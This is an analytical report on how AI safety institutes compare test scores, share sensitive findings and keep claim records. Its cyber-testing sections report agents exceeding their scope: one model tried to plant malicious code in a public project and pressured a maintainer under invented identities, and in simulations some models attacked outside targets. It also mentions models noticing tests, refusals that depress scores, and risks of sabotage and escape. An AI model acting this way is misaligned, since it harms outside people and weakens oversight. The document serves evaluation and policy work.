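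When calibration laboratories compare two results, one often comes from a reference laboratory whose value the others trust. AI institutes have no such reference, because nobody knows a language model's true score. They could partly make up for this by all testing the same downloadable model from time to time, as three of them did in the 2024 pilot. An institute that consistently scored the model higher or lower than the others would have reason to check its own methods.

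### When an institute changes its own test

Results from a single institute can also fail to be comparable. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 exercise that compared an existing simulated network with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. The testers gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

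In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI's investigation has not found any resulting real-world harm. The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

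AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October. By then it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring, and reassessed how it designs its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

These changes were sensible, but they make it harder to compare new scores with earlier ones. An agent that can't download a tool may fail a task that it would have completed in June. When live monitoring stops a run, the institute could count it as a failure or leave it out. Leaving it out may raise the score by removing runs in which the agent was struggling and turned to forbidden methods. Different instructions can also change the results. The July agents weren't specifically told to leave outside systems alone, and in the institute's later simulations a more explicit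 ban nearly eliminated such attacks by GPT-6 Astra.

In some of the old runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its intended scope. One agent also left accounts and instructions on a public website, where later agents found and used them. The runs therefore lacked the independence that the usual formulas for uncertainty require. Nine of the 10 runs came from the institute's 43 runs of Mythos 5 (21%), and one came from its 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). An ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence for a difference between the models, because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

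An institute in this position can estimate the effect of the new rules by retesting an older model. Suppose the older model solved 60% of tasks under the old rules and 50% under the new ones, and a newer model then solves 65% under the new rules. The newer model scores 15 points higher under the same rules, but comparing its 65% with the old 60% would suggest an improvement of only 5 points. To estimate the newer model's score under the old rules, the institute would have to assume that open internet access helps both models equally. A more capable model might make better use of the internet, or need it less, so the institute should repeat the test with several older models and report a range.

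*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports results for two newer models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same difficult network, all with their cyber safeguards disabled. Both newer models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The gap is so large that a statistical test is hardly necessary, but readers should check that unfinished runs were treated the same way for each model. These results can't be put on the same scale as those from April, because Claude Mythos Preview completed a smaller and weaker network then.

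The institute also moved one kind of test into full simulation, where an agent's actions could not reach real systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked outside targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did in such scenarios. This supports ranking the three models in simulation. Astra's simulated rate is not comparable with the 10 runs in 122, because the agents in those runs had a real internet connection and a model may behave differently when it suspects a test.

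### From scores to audits

Two institutes' audit verdicts can also differ in scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a system and draws a conclusion about the whole. One institute might find that the invented chat model refuses most requests for help with hacking, while another might find that the developer takes three weeks to notice customers who misuse it. Both could file their work under "cyber misuse", but the first verdict is about a model and the second is about a company, so the good result doesn't cancel the bad one.

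The next thing to compare is depth of access. The paper, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper describes this as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and examines a wider range of its risks. The paper sets this level as the near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper judged that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible yet.

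These levels were proposed for private auditors, but institutes could use them too. If institutes printed the level next to each verdict, an official could distinguish an audit based on two days of ordinary access from one based on three months of access that included logs and interviews with staff.

Depth matters less when an audit contradicts a claim. If one institute finds a case that breaks the developer's promise in two days of access, another institute's three months of work without finding one does not cancel that result. The contradiction stands unless the second institute can show that the failure came from a different version or a faulty test, or that the claim allowed for rare failures. An official should therefore check what each auditor saw before deferring to the deeper audit.

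Two audits at the same level aren't necessarily comparable. One AAL-1 audit might cover deliberate misuse, for example, while another covers theft of the model. The audits might also share evidence, and if both institutes relied on the developer's misuse figures, their agreement does little to confirm those figures.

Independence is harder to rate on a scale. The paper calls for auditors to be free from commercial and political influence and to disclose financial relationships. It also recommends waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing, and standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a favourable auditor. A government institute normally meets the commercial test more easily than a private firm, but it may depend on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model, or answer to a minister who wants good news. The most useful facts to compare are who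 chose the questions, who could end the audit, and who could change the text. The paper allows companies to correct factual errors as long as they can't influence the conclusions.

### A checklist

The checklist below combines these points. It is an inference from the guidance and cases above, not an agreed standard. The overall answer is the worst answer in any row. The last two rows apply only to audits.

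| What to check | Comparable | Comparable with limits | Not comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and version | Same property and conditions; the expected model version or versions | Small documented differences | Different properties, or an unknown version |
| Purpose | Both seek best performance, or both seek typical use | One purpose is unclear but the methods are similar | One seeks best performance and the other typical use |
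| Scoring | Same rubric, grader and rule for combining attempts | Different graders, with a measured difference between them | Different scoring and no saved answers to rescore |
| Prompts, effort, attempts, safeguards and host | Matched, or different for a reason that fits the purpose | Different, but reruns show the likely effect | Different or undocumented, with an unknown effect |
| Tasks | Shared, or random samples from one pool | Different pools, linked by models tested on both | Different pools with no link |
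| Scope and access | Same scope and similar evidence | Same scope, but one auditor saw much more | Different scope |
| Independence | Similar safeguards, openly stated | One auditor had less freedom, in a known way | Nobody outside can tell who controlled the findings |

An institute should complete the table before it looks at the size of the gap, since people are more inclined to find fault with a comparison when they dislike its result. It should also judge comparability separately from the statistical finding. The scores of 83 and 87 on random samples from one pool are comparable under this checklist, but the comparison is inconclusive and the institutes would need to test on more tasks. More tasks would not help two institutes that had used different graders and deleted the answers.

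An answer of "comparable with limits" should always state the limits. For the UK institute's cyber scores before and after October 2026, it might read, "The later tests restricted internet access; three older models scored 6 to 12 points lower under the new rules." If no older models had been retested under the new rules, the answer would be "not comparable". The answer is also "not comparable" in the earlier case, where US CAISI tested the chat model without safeguards and the UK institute tested the version on sale. Both findings can go into a registry, but under separate claims.

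## Deciding what to share, and with whom

An institute that has tested the invented chat model holds the 2% result, the 300 requests, the six answers that gave real help, notes on which wordings got past the safeguards, and whatever the developer explained in confidence. An official in Nairobi may need only the 2% result. The developer needs the six answers to fix the problem, and a second institute that wants to repeat the test needs the requests. Anyone trying to get past the safeguards would find the notes on wording most useful.

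### The Canadian guidance

*What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the most detailed official advice on dividing up such material. It was the Canadian institute's contribution to the Seoul meeting of July 2026, and comes from ISED, the industry department that leads the institute. The paper recommends disclosing as much as possible by default. At a minimum, evaluators should state the test's purpose and the uses it applies to, the method, the exact model and settings, the result's limits and uncertainty, and any conflict of interest.

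For the chat model, this minimum would fit in a paragraph. The institute would state the claim and its conditions, describe the grading, and add that the true rate is probably between about 1% and 4%. It should also mention that it needs the developer's consent to test the next model, because a reader would consider that a conflict of interest even though the institute might not.

Beyond the minimum, how much detail to share depends on the audience. The public should get enough to understand a result without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted bodies, such as governments and evaluation networks, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need full details of a vulnerability to fix it.

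ISED identifies three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold. Some datasets are dangerous, such as questions and answers about making a weapon. Attackers could use testers' findings about how to get past safeguards. Ordinary test questions lose their value once they are public, because they may end up in developers' training data. A later model may then score well because it has already seen the questions, a problem known as contamination.

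A report can reveal the method behind a failure even if it withholds the prompts. The institute would have done this if it had reported that all six failures came from people posing as an employee with a lost password. ISED therefore asks evaluators to consider what a reader could infer from each detail.

The guidance is less helpful about the trusted bodies. It names the Network's members as suitable recipients of methods for bypassing safeguards, but they are ten governments with different security arrangements and foreign policies. It also leaves others to define the "appropriate controls".

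### Two questions about each item

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a rule for the two institutes that then had the most to share. If sharing an item would be useful, the institute asks whether the item contains proprietary information, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase national security risks. If both answers are no, the institute shares the item with the whole Network by default. If either is yes, it withholds the item from the Network for now, but may still share it with a particular ally. It decides less clear cases individually.

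The table applies the rule to five items. Thurnherr assigns the first four to these tiers. The yes and no answers, and all of the last row, are inferences.

| Item | Proprietary? | Harmful if leaked? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test standard | No | No | Share with the Network |
| General test software, such as Inspect | No | No | Share with the Network |
| Result before the model's release | Yes | Unclear | Keep from the Network, perhaps share with an ally |
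| Result after release | Unclear | Unclear | Decide case by case |
| Dangerous-task dataset | No, if the institute wrote it | Yes | Keep from the Network, perhaps share with an ally |

The row for results after release covers too much, and Thurnherr accepts that her categories need splitting. Anyone with an account could have obtained the 2% figure for the chat model, and it tells an attacker very little, so it passes both questions, but the six harmful answers do not. A score from a version without safeguards raises a further problem, because the developer may have supplied that version in confidence. Institutes should therefore sort each part of a report separately, so that the most sensitive page doesn't limit who can see the rest.

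Her list has no entry for a dangerous-task dataset. The closest is "detailed evaluation methods", which can include the tasks themselves, and she leaves those methods to case-by-case judgement. But a leaked set of correct answers about weapons would clearly aid misuse, so under her rule it belongs in the most restricted tier. ISED would allow such a dataset to go to vetted recipients with a legitimate need, which may be a similar restriction in practice.

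ISED and Thurnherr disagree more about methods for getting past safeguards. ISED would let evaluators send these securely to Network members, but Thurnherr's rule would keep most such methods out of the Network. A sensible test is whether the recipient plans to retest the model, since an institute that only wants the verdict doesn't need the method.

Wider sharing increases the chance of a leak. If each of ten institutes independently had a 2% chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The 2% is invented, but attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying and failing to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and it treated both incidents as near misses.

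As a precaution, each organisation can limit which of its staff see which information. METR (2026) assigns information to six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and the policy covers its relationships with developers as well as access to their models. Institutes that exchange documents would need to agree on what such labels mean, since an institute in Paris may circulate "confidential" documents more widely than one in Tokyo.

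Holding back results until release also gives other governments less time to prepare. If the UK institute finds in March that a model due in April can break into poorly defended networks, they lose a month. Thurnherr worries that early sharing would damage relations with the company and might help competitors. A warning without the model's name, the score or the method would avoid most of that harm and still give a foreign cybersecurity agency reason to hurry.

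### Assumptions that no longer hold

Thurnherr warned that her framework would need frequent revision because it relied on temporary conditions. She treated the UK and US institutes as a pair, each close to the leading companies and better informed than the other members. But the UK institute lost access to new models for weeks in autumn 2026, and it can no longer assume that it will be the one deciding what to pass on. For her first tier, Thurnherr also assumed that the US institute wanted to build trust by being open, but US CAISI no longer releases its reports on particular systems.

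She also thought it was very important to keep companies' goodwill, but expected this to matter less if institutes gained powers to compel access. Goodwill still matters to the UK institute, but an offended developer can't simply stop cooperating with the EU AI Office.

### The Five Eyes channel

Some institutes already share more with close allies than with the Network. On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that began in May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will regularly exchange information on frontier model capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, and work on standards that could let each country recognise the other's security practices. They will also improve information-sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes is the intelligence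 alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

The earlier text, the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), was mostly about research and did not mention intelligence channels. It promised the Canadian institute a share of Britain's priority access to a national computing facility for their joint work. Its commitment on staff was also firmer, as the two governments agreed to set up measures for exchanges and secondments, whereas in 2026 they are "exploring" staff exchanges, along with coordinated evaluations. After two years, the partnership has not obviously led to much joint testing outside the Network's exercises.

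Four Network members belong to the Five Eyes, but France, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya do not. The announcement doesn't define sensitive reporting or confirm that evaluation results would be shared this way, but if they are, the other six members are unlikely to see them. Intelligence partners normally need the originator's permission before they pass anything on. Canada might therefore know that a model has a serious flaw and be unable to tell Japan, even though the two countries' institutes had tested models together.

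For Britain and Canada this is still a reasonable arrangement. Some findings are too dangerous to share among ten governments, and an existing secure channel is better than email. But the channel could become the easy choice for all awkward findings, including those that would pass both of Thurnherr's questions. The members could limit this by agreeing that whoever restricts a finding also writes a version for the others, even one as short as "we tested this claim and do not support it; the evidence is restricted".

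Membership of the alliance doesn't guarantee access either, as the UK institute had found only weeks before the renewal.

### Limits in contracts and law

An institute may lack the right to share a finding. Developers that provide models voluntarily can attach conditions, and most of their detailed agreements with institutes are unpublished. Several laws also apply, regardless of what the contract allows.

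The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority. The penalties include dismissal and up to a year in prison. US CAISI's staff would need the developer's consent or another legal basis before sending such material to London. Foreign officials also need clearance and the US government's agreement to see classified results.

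Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to protect the trade secrets and source code that it obtains. It may exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The EU AI Office therefore needs such an arrangement before it can pass a confidential claim record to Ottawa or Singapore. Most of the other institutes don't regulate anything, so lawyers might also dispute whether they count as regulatory authorities.

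Other laws protect what an institute receives. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it an offence for officials to disclose confidential information obtained from another state if the disclosure is damaging. Canada's Access to Information Act requires officials to refuse requests for information that a foreign government supplied in confidence, unless that government consents or has published it. A sender should therefore mark material as confidential before sending it, because a Canadian official may struggle to argue later that an unmarked spreadsheet was supplied in confidence.

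The best time to agree on what can be shared is before the test. An institute could ask for an access agreement under which every Network member receives the claim and verdict on the day of release, and named institutes can see the evidence on request unless the developer objects in writing within ten working days. A developer might refuse, but it has less reason to before the institute has found anything embarrassing. If the institute waits until the results are in, it has to negotiate each request to share them separately.

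### What Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders publish

The terms developers gave private assessors in late 2026 are a useful guide to what an institute might obtain, because the assessors described many of them publicly. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. It said outsiders with deep access can publish evidence and reasoned conclusions instead.

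*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes Anthropic's three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest level, Anthropic decides what evaluators see and must approve what they publish. At the second, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic may require them to remove certain categories of material, but they can publish their opinion of whether the removal was justified. METR, the only evaluator at the third level, has much deeper access and similar publication rights.

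OpenAI followed a month later, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of the arrangements. Mowshowitz quotes more of Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

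| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope |
| What the company can seek to remove | Material in set categories; Anthropic decides what falls into them | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
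| Other limits | No customer data or legally privileged material, and normally nothing on model architecture | No published results on internal-only models | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| What the assessor can reveal about the limits | The access it actually had, and its view of the redactions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions | How redactions affected its conclusions, and any refusal to attest |

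On paper, Anthropic's terms are more generous than OpenAI's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. But Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will be able to see what the public version omits.

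How a company uses its right to veto or redact a review can matter more than how broad that right is. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, published on 20 October, was done under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks later, examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to give its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the set categories described in October. Why the terms differed is unclear.

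The October review also shows some of what redactions can hide. According to 春夏冬, METR had seen the full version of Anthropic's risk report and concluded that two ways models might sabotage safety research were riskier, and the company's monitoring weaker, than a reader of the public version would think. METR recommended that Anthropic release four of the redacted items. This is only one case, but here the missing information would have made readers more worried.

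OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be a serious limit for an institute. A government may care about a model that a company uses only for its own research, particularly if that model could escape the company's control. Under these terms, Transluce can tell the company's board committee about such a model but not the public. An institute would need an exception that lets it share results with other governments.

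Developers also want time to repair problems before outsiders publish them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, lists this among the principles OpenAI issued in September. The request is fair when assessors have found a way to get past safeguards, since early publication would help attackers. There is less reason to delay a finding that a company's claim was too broad, because the company can correct the wording quickly.

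If an institute can win only one concession from a developer, it should probably be the right to say that something has been withheld and whether the conclusion depends on it. The developer gives up little, and foreign readers can then tell a thin audit from a thorough one whose evidence is secret. All three arrangements in the table include some form of this right.

Even so, the reader has to accept a judgement without seeing the grounds for it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards that way. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies rarely make structured claims that outsiders could verify. Her argument is most persuasive where experts disagree about what the evidence means. Readers lose less information by relying on a trusted summary when the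 result is a simple rate on a well-understood test.

Institutes could go further than private assessors by showing each other the evidence in confidence, but terms like METR's would not permit that. Anthropic keeps the embedded team separate even from the rest of METR, and has stressed that other organisations cannot use the arrangement to obtain its information. The company aims to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Before that proposal becomes established practice, the institutes could ask for rules on sharing evidence with one another.

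### Sharing a finding without its test

An institute that can't release its test can still let others check some of its work, most easily by describing the test. ISED recommends explaining how evaluators created and validated a sensitive dataset, with enough metadata for others to judge the results. For the 300 requests, the institute might report who wrote them and when, how many fell under each broad type of attack, and how often two graders agreed. A colleague in Seoul could then notice that only 12 requests concerned stolen passwords, too few to support a claim about that type of attack. The colleague would still have to trust that the institute had described its test accurately.

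Synthetic examples help with that. The institute writes a few new requests in the same style but changes the dangerous details, for example by asking for help breaking into a fictional system with no real equivalent. Readers can then see how hard and how natural the wording is. But the institute chooses the examples, and may choose ones that are better than its typical requests. Developers can also learn from them, so a large set of realistic examples could partly contaminate the test they were meant to protect.

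An institute can also keep some tasks secret and run them for others on request. Suppose it splits 300 harmless test questions at random, publishes 200 and keeps 100. A later model answers 80% of the published questions correctly and 65% of the secret ones. The 95% interval for the gap is about 4 to 26 points, so the model has probably benefited from seeing the published questions or close copies of them. The 65% is the better estimate of its ability. ISED considers the Network's members well suited to keeping such questions, but nobody has settled how many to withhold. ISED expects that contamination would fall substantially only if a large proportion were withheld, because developers can generate new training material from whatever is public.

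If Singapore's institute wanted to use the secret questions, it would give the holder access to a model and receive a score. It would have to trust the holder to ask the right questions and grade the answers properly. It could check this by submitting two versions of the model under code names, one deliberately weakened, and seeing whether the scores ranked them correctly. The holder could also publish a cryptographic hash of the questions in advance, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. This would later prove that the holder had not swapped the questions, but it would not show that the questions were good.

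Secret questions also become less secret each time somebody uses them. When an institute sends them to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record them. The access agreement should forbid the developer from keeping the questions or training on them, but a breach would be hard for outsiders to detect.

Attested execution is a hardware method meant to let an institute test a model without seeing its inner workings or revealing the questions to the developer. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, June 2025) proposes running the audit inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the institute sends in the encrypted test. The chip takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer can vouch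 for. Both sides check that fingerprint against the program they agreed on before they release the keys that decrypt their data. The program then runs the test and produces a signed score, and a third institute can verify the signature later without access to the model or the test.

The researchers built a prototype and ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1 models. This is encouraging for tests that use fixed questions, which need nothing from outside the sealed environment. Tests of agents would be harder, because agents work with websites, files and other software. The largest commercial models also run across many chips, and all of those chips would have to be inside the protected system.

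Anyone who receives an attested score still has to trust the chip. In 2025 researchers showed that a person with physical access to a server could attach inexpensive equipment to its memory and extract secrets from several widely used kinds of trusted environment. The server may belong to the developer or to a cloud company that does business with the developer, so a neutral host would reduce the risk.

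The signature also proves only that a particular program ran a particular model on a particular file of questions. If the 300 requests are unrealistic, or the grading model misses half the harmful answers, the chip will still sign the misleading score. The developer might supply a model that differs from the one it sells, unless it publishes a fingerprint of the commercial version and somebody can check that customers receive that version. Even an identical model may behave differently if it recognises the test, and the result won't reflect any filters the developer runs outside the model. An institute in Kenya that receives an attested 2% can be fairly sure that nobody changed the number afterwards, but it must still rely on whoever wrote the test to have written a good one.

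## Designing the record and keeping it current

An official in Nairobi who receives a score from an institute in London needs to know what the institute tested, under what conditions, and whether the finding still holds. A claim record should give this information on one page. It can't contain all the evidence, so it also has to list who holds the rest and how to request it.

### The fields

In the table below, "guidance" marks items that official documents already list for evaluators to report, "research" marks proposals from academic papers, and "new" marks a proposal that goes beyond both.

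| Field | What it contains | Who can see it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A permanent code for the claim and a version number for the record | Public | Research; version number new |
| Claim | The developer's wording, if any, and the version the auditor checked | Public | Research |
| Model and version | Name, exact build and host | Public; build codes of unreleased models restricted | Guidance |
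| Auditor | A permanent code for the institute, and who ran the test | Public | Research; code new |
| Access | Time, safeguards on or off, logs, staff, and any requests the developer refused | Public; contract restricted | Research |
| Conditions | Settings, tools, environment and known faults | Public in outline; details that would help attackers restricted | Guidance |
| Method version | The test's name and version number | Public; sensitive tasks restricted | Guidance |
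| Result | Counts, unfinished runs, the uncertainty and how the institute calculated it | Public | Guidance; unfinished runs new |
| Verdict | Supported, contradicted or undecidable | Public | Research |
| Restrictions | What the finding does not cover, and what the institute has withheld | Public | Guidance |
| Conflicts of interest | The auditor's ties to the developer | Public | Guidance |
| Evidence location | Who holds the logs, how to request them, and a digital fingerprint of each file | Public; the logs themselves restricted | Research; fingerprints new |
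| Dates | Test, publication and next review | Public | New |
| Status | In progress, current, under review, disputed, superseded or withdrawn, with a reason | Public | Research; this list new |

The guidance comes from ISED and the Network. The three verdicts come from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, and the claim identifiers and changeable status come from the Oxford paper that first proposed a registry.

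The record needs to identify the auditor by a code because institutes' names change. NIST's news list has items about the American institute under three sets of initials. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) still calls the British one the "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute". Anyone searching a registry by name would miss some of an institute's work.

The result field should give raw counts as well as a percentage, so that a reader who prefers a different statistical model can redo the calculation. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, argue that evaluators should state which statistical model they used.

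No field should be left blank, because a blank could mean that there was nothing to report, that the institute withheld something, or that somebody forgot to fill it in. The institute should write "none", "withheld" or "unknown", with a reason for the last two.

ISED expects evaluators to use report templates more often, and points to one from US CAISI. The simplest place for the record is the first page of such a template, so that staff enter each fact only once. ISED also warns that rigid formats can encourage gaming and limit innovation, so the record needs some free text for conditions that the form's designers did not anticipate.

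### The evidence behind the record

Most of the evidence stays with the institute. The Network asks evaluators to keep task logs, which record what the tested model did, and judge logs, which record how a second model graded it. Evaluators should also keep the model version, the provider, the prompts, the settings and the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the test software. Each run needs a label showing whether it was for debugging, for tuning or for the final result. Without the label, someone reading the records later might mistake a failed trial run for a final result.

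*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to read such logs. Staff of both the UK institute and US CAISI helped write the paper, which advises analysts to find out how the task was scored, how the model was set up, what software and tools it had, and what its instructions said.

They also give an example of why tool replies belong in the log. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which gave the models a clue that they were in a test. Researchers discovered this only later, and they could not have found it in logs that kept only prompts and final answers.

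In the paper's main example, agents scored unexpectedly low on 40 hacking challenges, which they attempted ten times each. When the team read some of the transcripts, they found agents declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" missed refusals worded differently, so the team built a scanner, a model that reads each transcript and gives it one of four grades, from no refusal to persistent refusal. An official who saw only the score might have concluded that the agents lacked the skill.

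The scanner's prompt, model and version are therefore part of the evidence. Dubois and colleagues recommend checking a scanner against human labels, including on transcripts where it found nothing, and repeating the check whenever its model changes.

Analysts often remove incomplete runs before analyzing the rest, as Dubois and colleagues do in their example. This is sensible for many questions, but it can raise a score, so an institute should keep the original files and report how many runs it removed.

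Old logs also let institutes find past mistakes. According to NIST, US CAISI built an AI tool to search its historical transcripts for cheating. It could not have searched them if it had kept only the scores. Institutes should keep logs for at least as long as anyone might rely on the record.

For tests on simulated networks, the list should also include a copy of the network, because the commit hash covers only the test software and the fault may be in a router.

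### A worked record: the Zero Energy tests

The tests that the UK institute ran in late 2026 and reported on 1 December had that problem. Its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether models can find and exploit a way into a network when its builders did not deliberately leave one.

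*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test conditions in detail. AISI built the network with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its computers. Each model had to obtain an administrator's password hash (the stored, scrambled form of the password), which would give it control of the Windows systems in the research section.

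The claim record below arranges the published facts in the proposed form. AISI has not issued a record for these tests. The identifier, the wording of the claim, the verdict and the uncertainty ranges are illustrative, and "AISI to supply" marks details the institute would have to add.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | UK-0001, version 1.0; part A is GPT-6.2 Astra and part B is GPT-6 Astra |
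| Claim | Without human help, the model can take control of the research section of Zero Energy, under the conditions below |
| Model and version | A: a pre-release version. B: GPT-6 Astra. Exact builds: AISI to supply |
| Auditor | UK AI Security Institute, which ran the tests |
| Access | Cyber safeguards disabled. Other access: AISI to supply |
| Conditions | The model started on an attacker's computer with network access but no login details for the company's systems. Automated protection was on, but no person or AI responded to attacks. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, was off. Software updates dated from before September 2026. A router set-up error let the model reach protected internal services directly |
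| Method version | Zero Energy; version number: AISI to supply |
| Result | A: 12 successes in 12 runs (95% interval 74–100%); median 15.4 hours and $168. B: 11 in 11 completed runs (72–100%), and one unfinished; median 42.6 hours and $429 |
| Verdict | Supported |
| Restrictions | Does not cover the models with safeguards on, networks with active defenders, or an attacker who must first break in from outside |
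| Conflicts of interest | The institute needs developers' consent to test their models, and it also built the network |
| Evidence location | Public report; logs with AISI. Fingerprints: AISI to supply |
| Dates | A: tested 10–13 November 2026. B: AISI to supply. Published 1 December 2026. Review in March 2027 |
| Status | Current |

The record has two parts because the models may need different corrections later. The verdict is "supported" because this is an existence claim, and one valid success is enough to support it.

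The uncertainty ranges apply only to further runs on the same network. Twelve runs show that GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy was not a fluke, but all twelve used one network. That network was also unusual, since Zorz notes that it was small and had no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations depend on.

GPT-6 Astra's unfinished run illustrates why the record needs the full count. EconoTimes reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth run, so leaving it out of the success rate is reasonable. A reader who counted it as a failure would get a rate of 92%, with an interval of about 62% to nearly 100%.

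The record should also specify which version of the model was tested. The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ended on 13 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. OpenAI may not have changed the model in those four days, but the record should not apply the result to the released model until OpenAI confirms that the two versions match.

### How a careless summary would overstate the result

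Someone who had read the news could write in good faith, "GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-defended company in five hours for $50." The five-hour figure appears in the headlines *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

That was the fastest of the 12 runs. As Constantin explains further down, it took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took roughly three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

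"Well-defended" is also too strong. The network had many good defences, but nobody was watching it. In a real company, a security team might notice an intruder during those 15 hours and disconnect the machines. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard because it did not work well with the software that simulated the network.

The phrase "break into" leaves out the router error. AISI had intended the models to compromise the company's outward-facing computers first, but the error let the models skip that step by disguising their traffic as coming from inside the network. The tests therefore don't show how often the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

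Finally, readers may take "GPT-6.2 Astra" to mean the product that customers use, but AISI tested a version with its cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker might still get past the safeguards, but that is a separate claim and would need its own record.

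A more accurate summary is hardly longer: "With safeguards off and nobody defending the network, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated company in all 12 runs, helped by a set-up error."

The router error is also not a good reason to dismiss the result. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, so if it faced the same error, the error alone was not enough for a model to succeed. The successful models also did original security research and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. Better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance might have improved the results. The restrictions field should therefore include reasons why the result may be too low as well as too high.

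### Following the record through four changes

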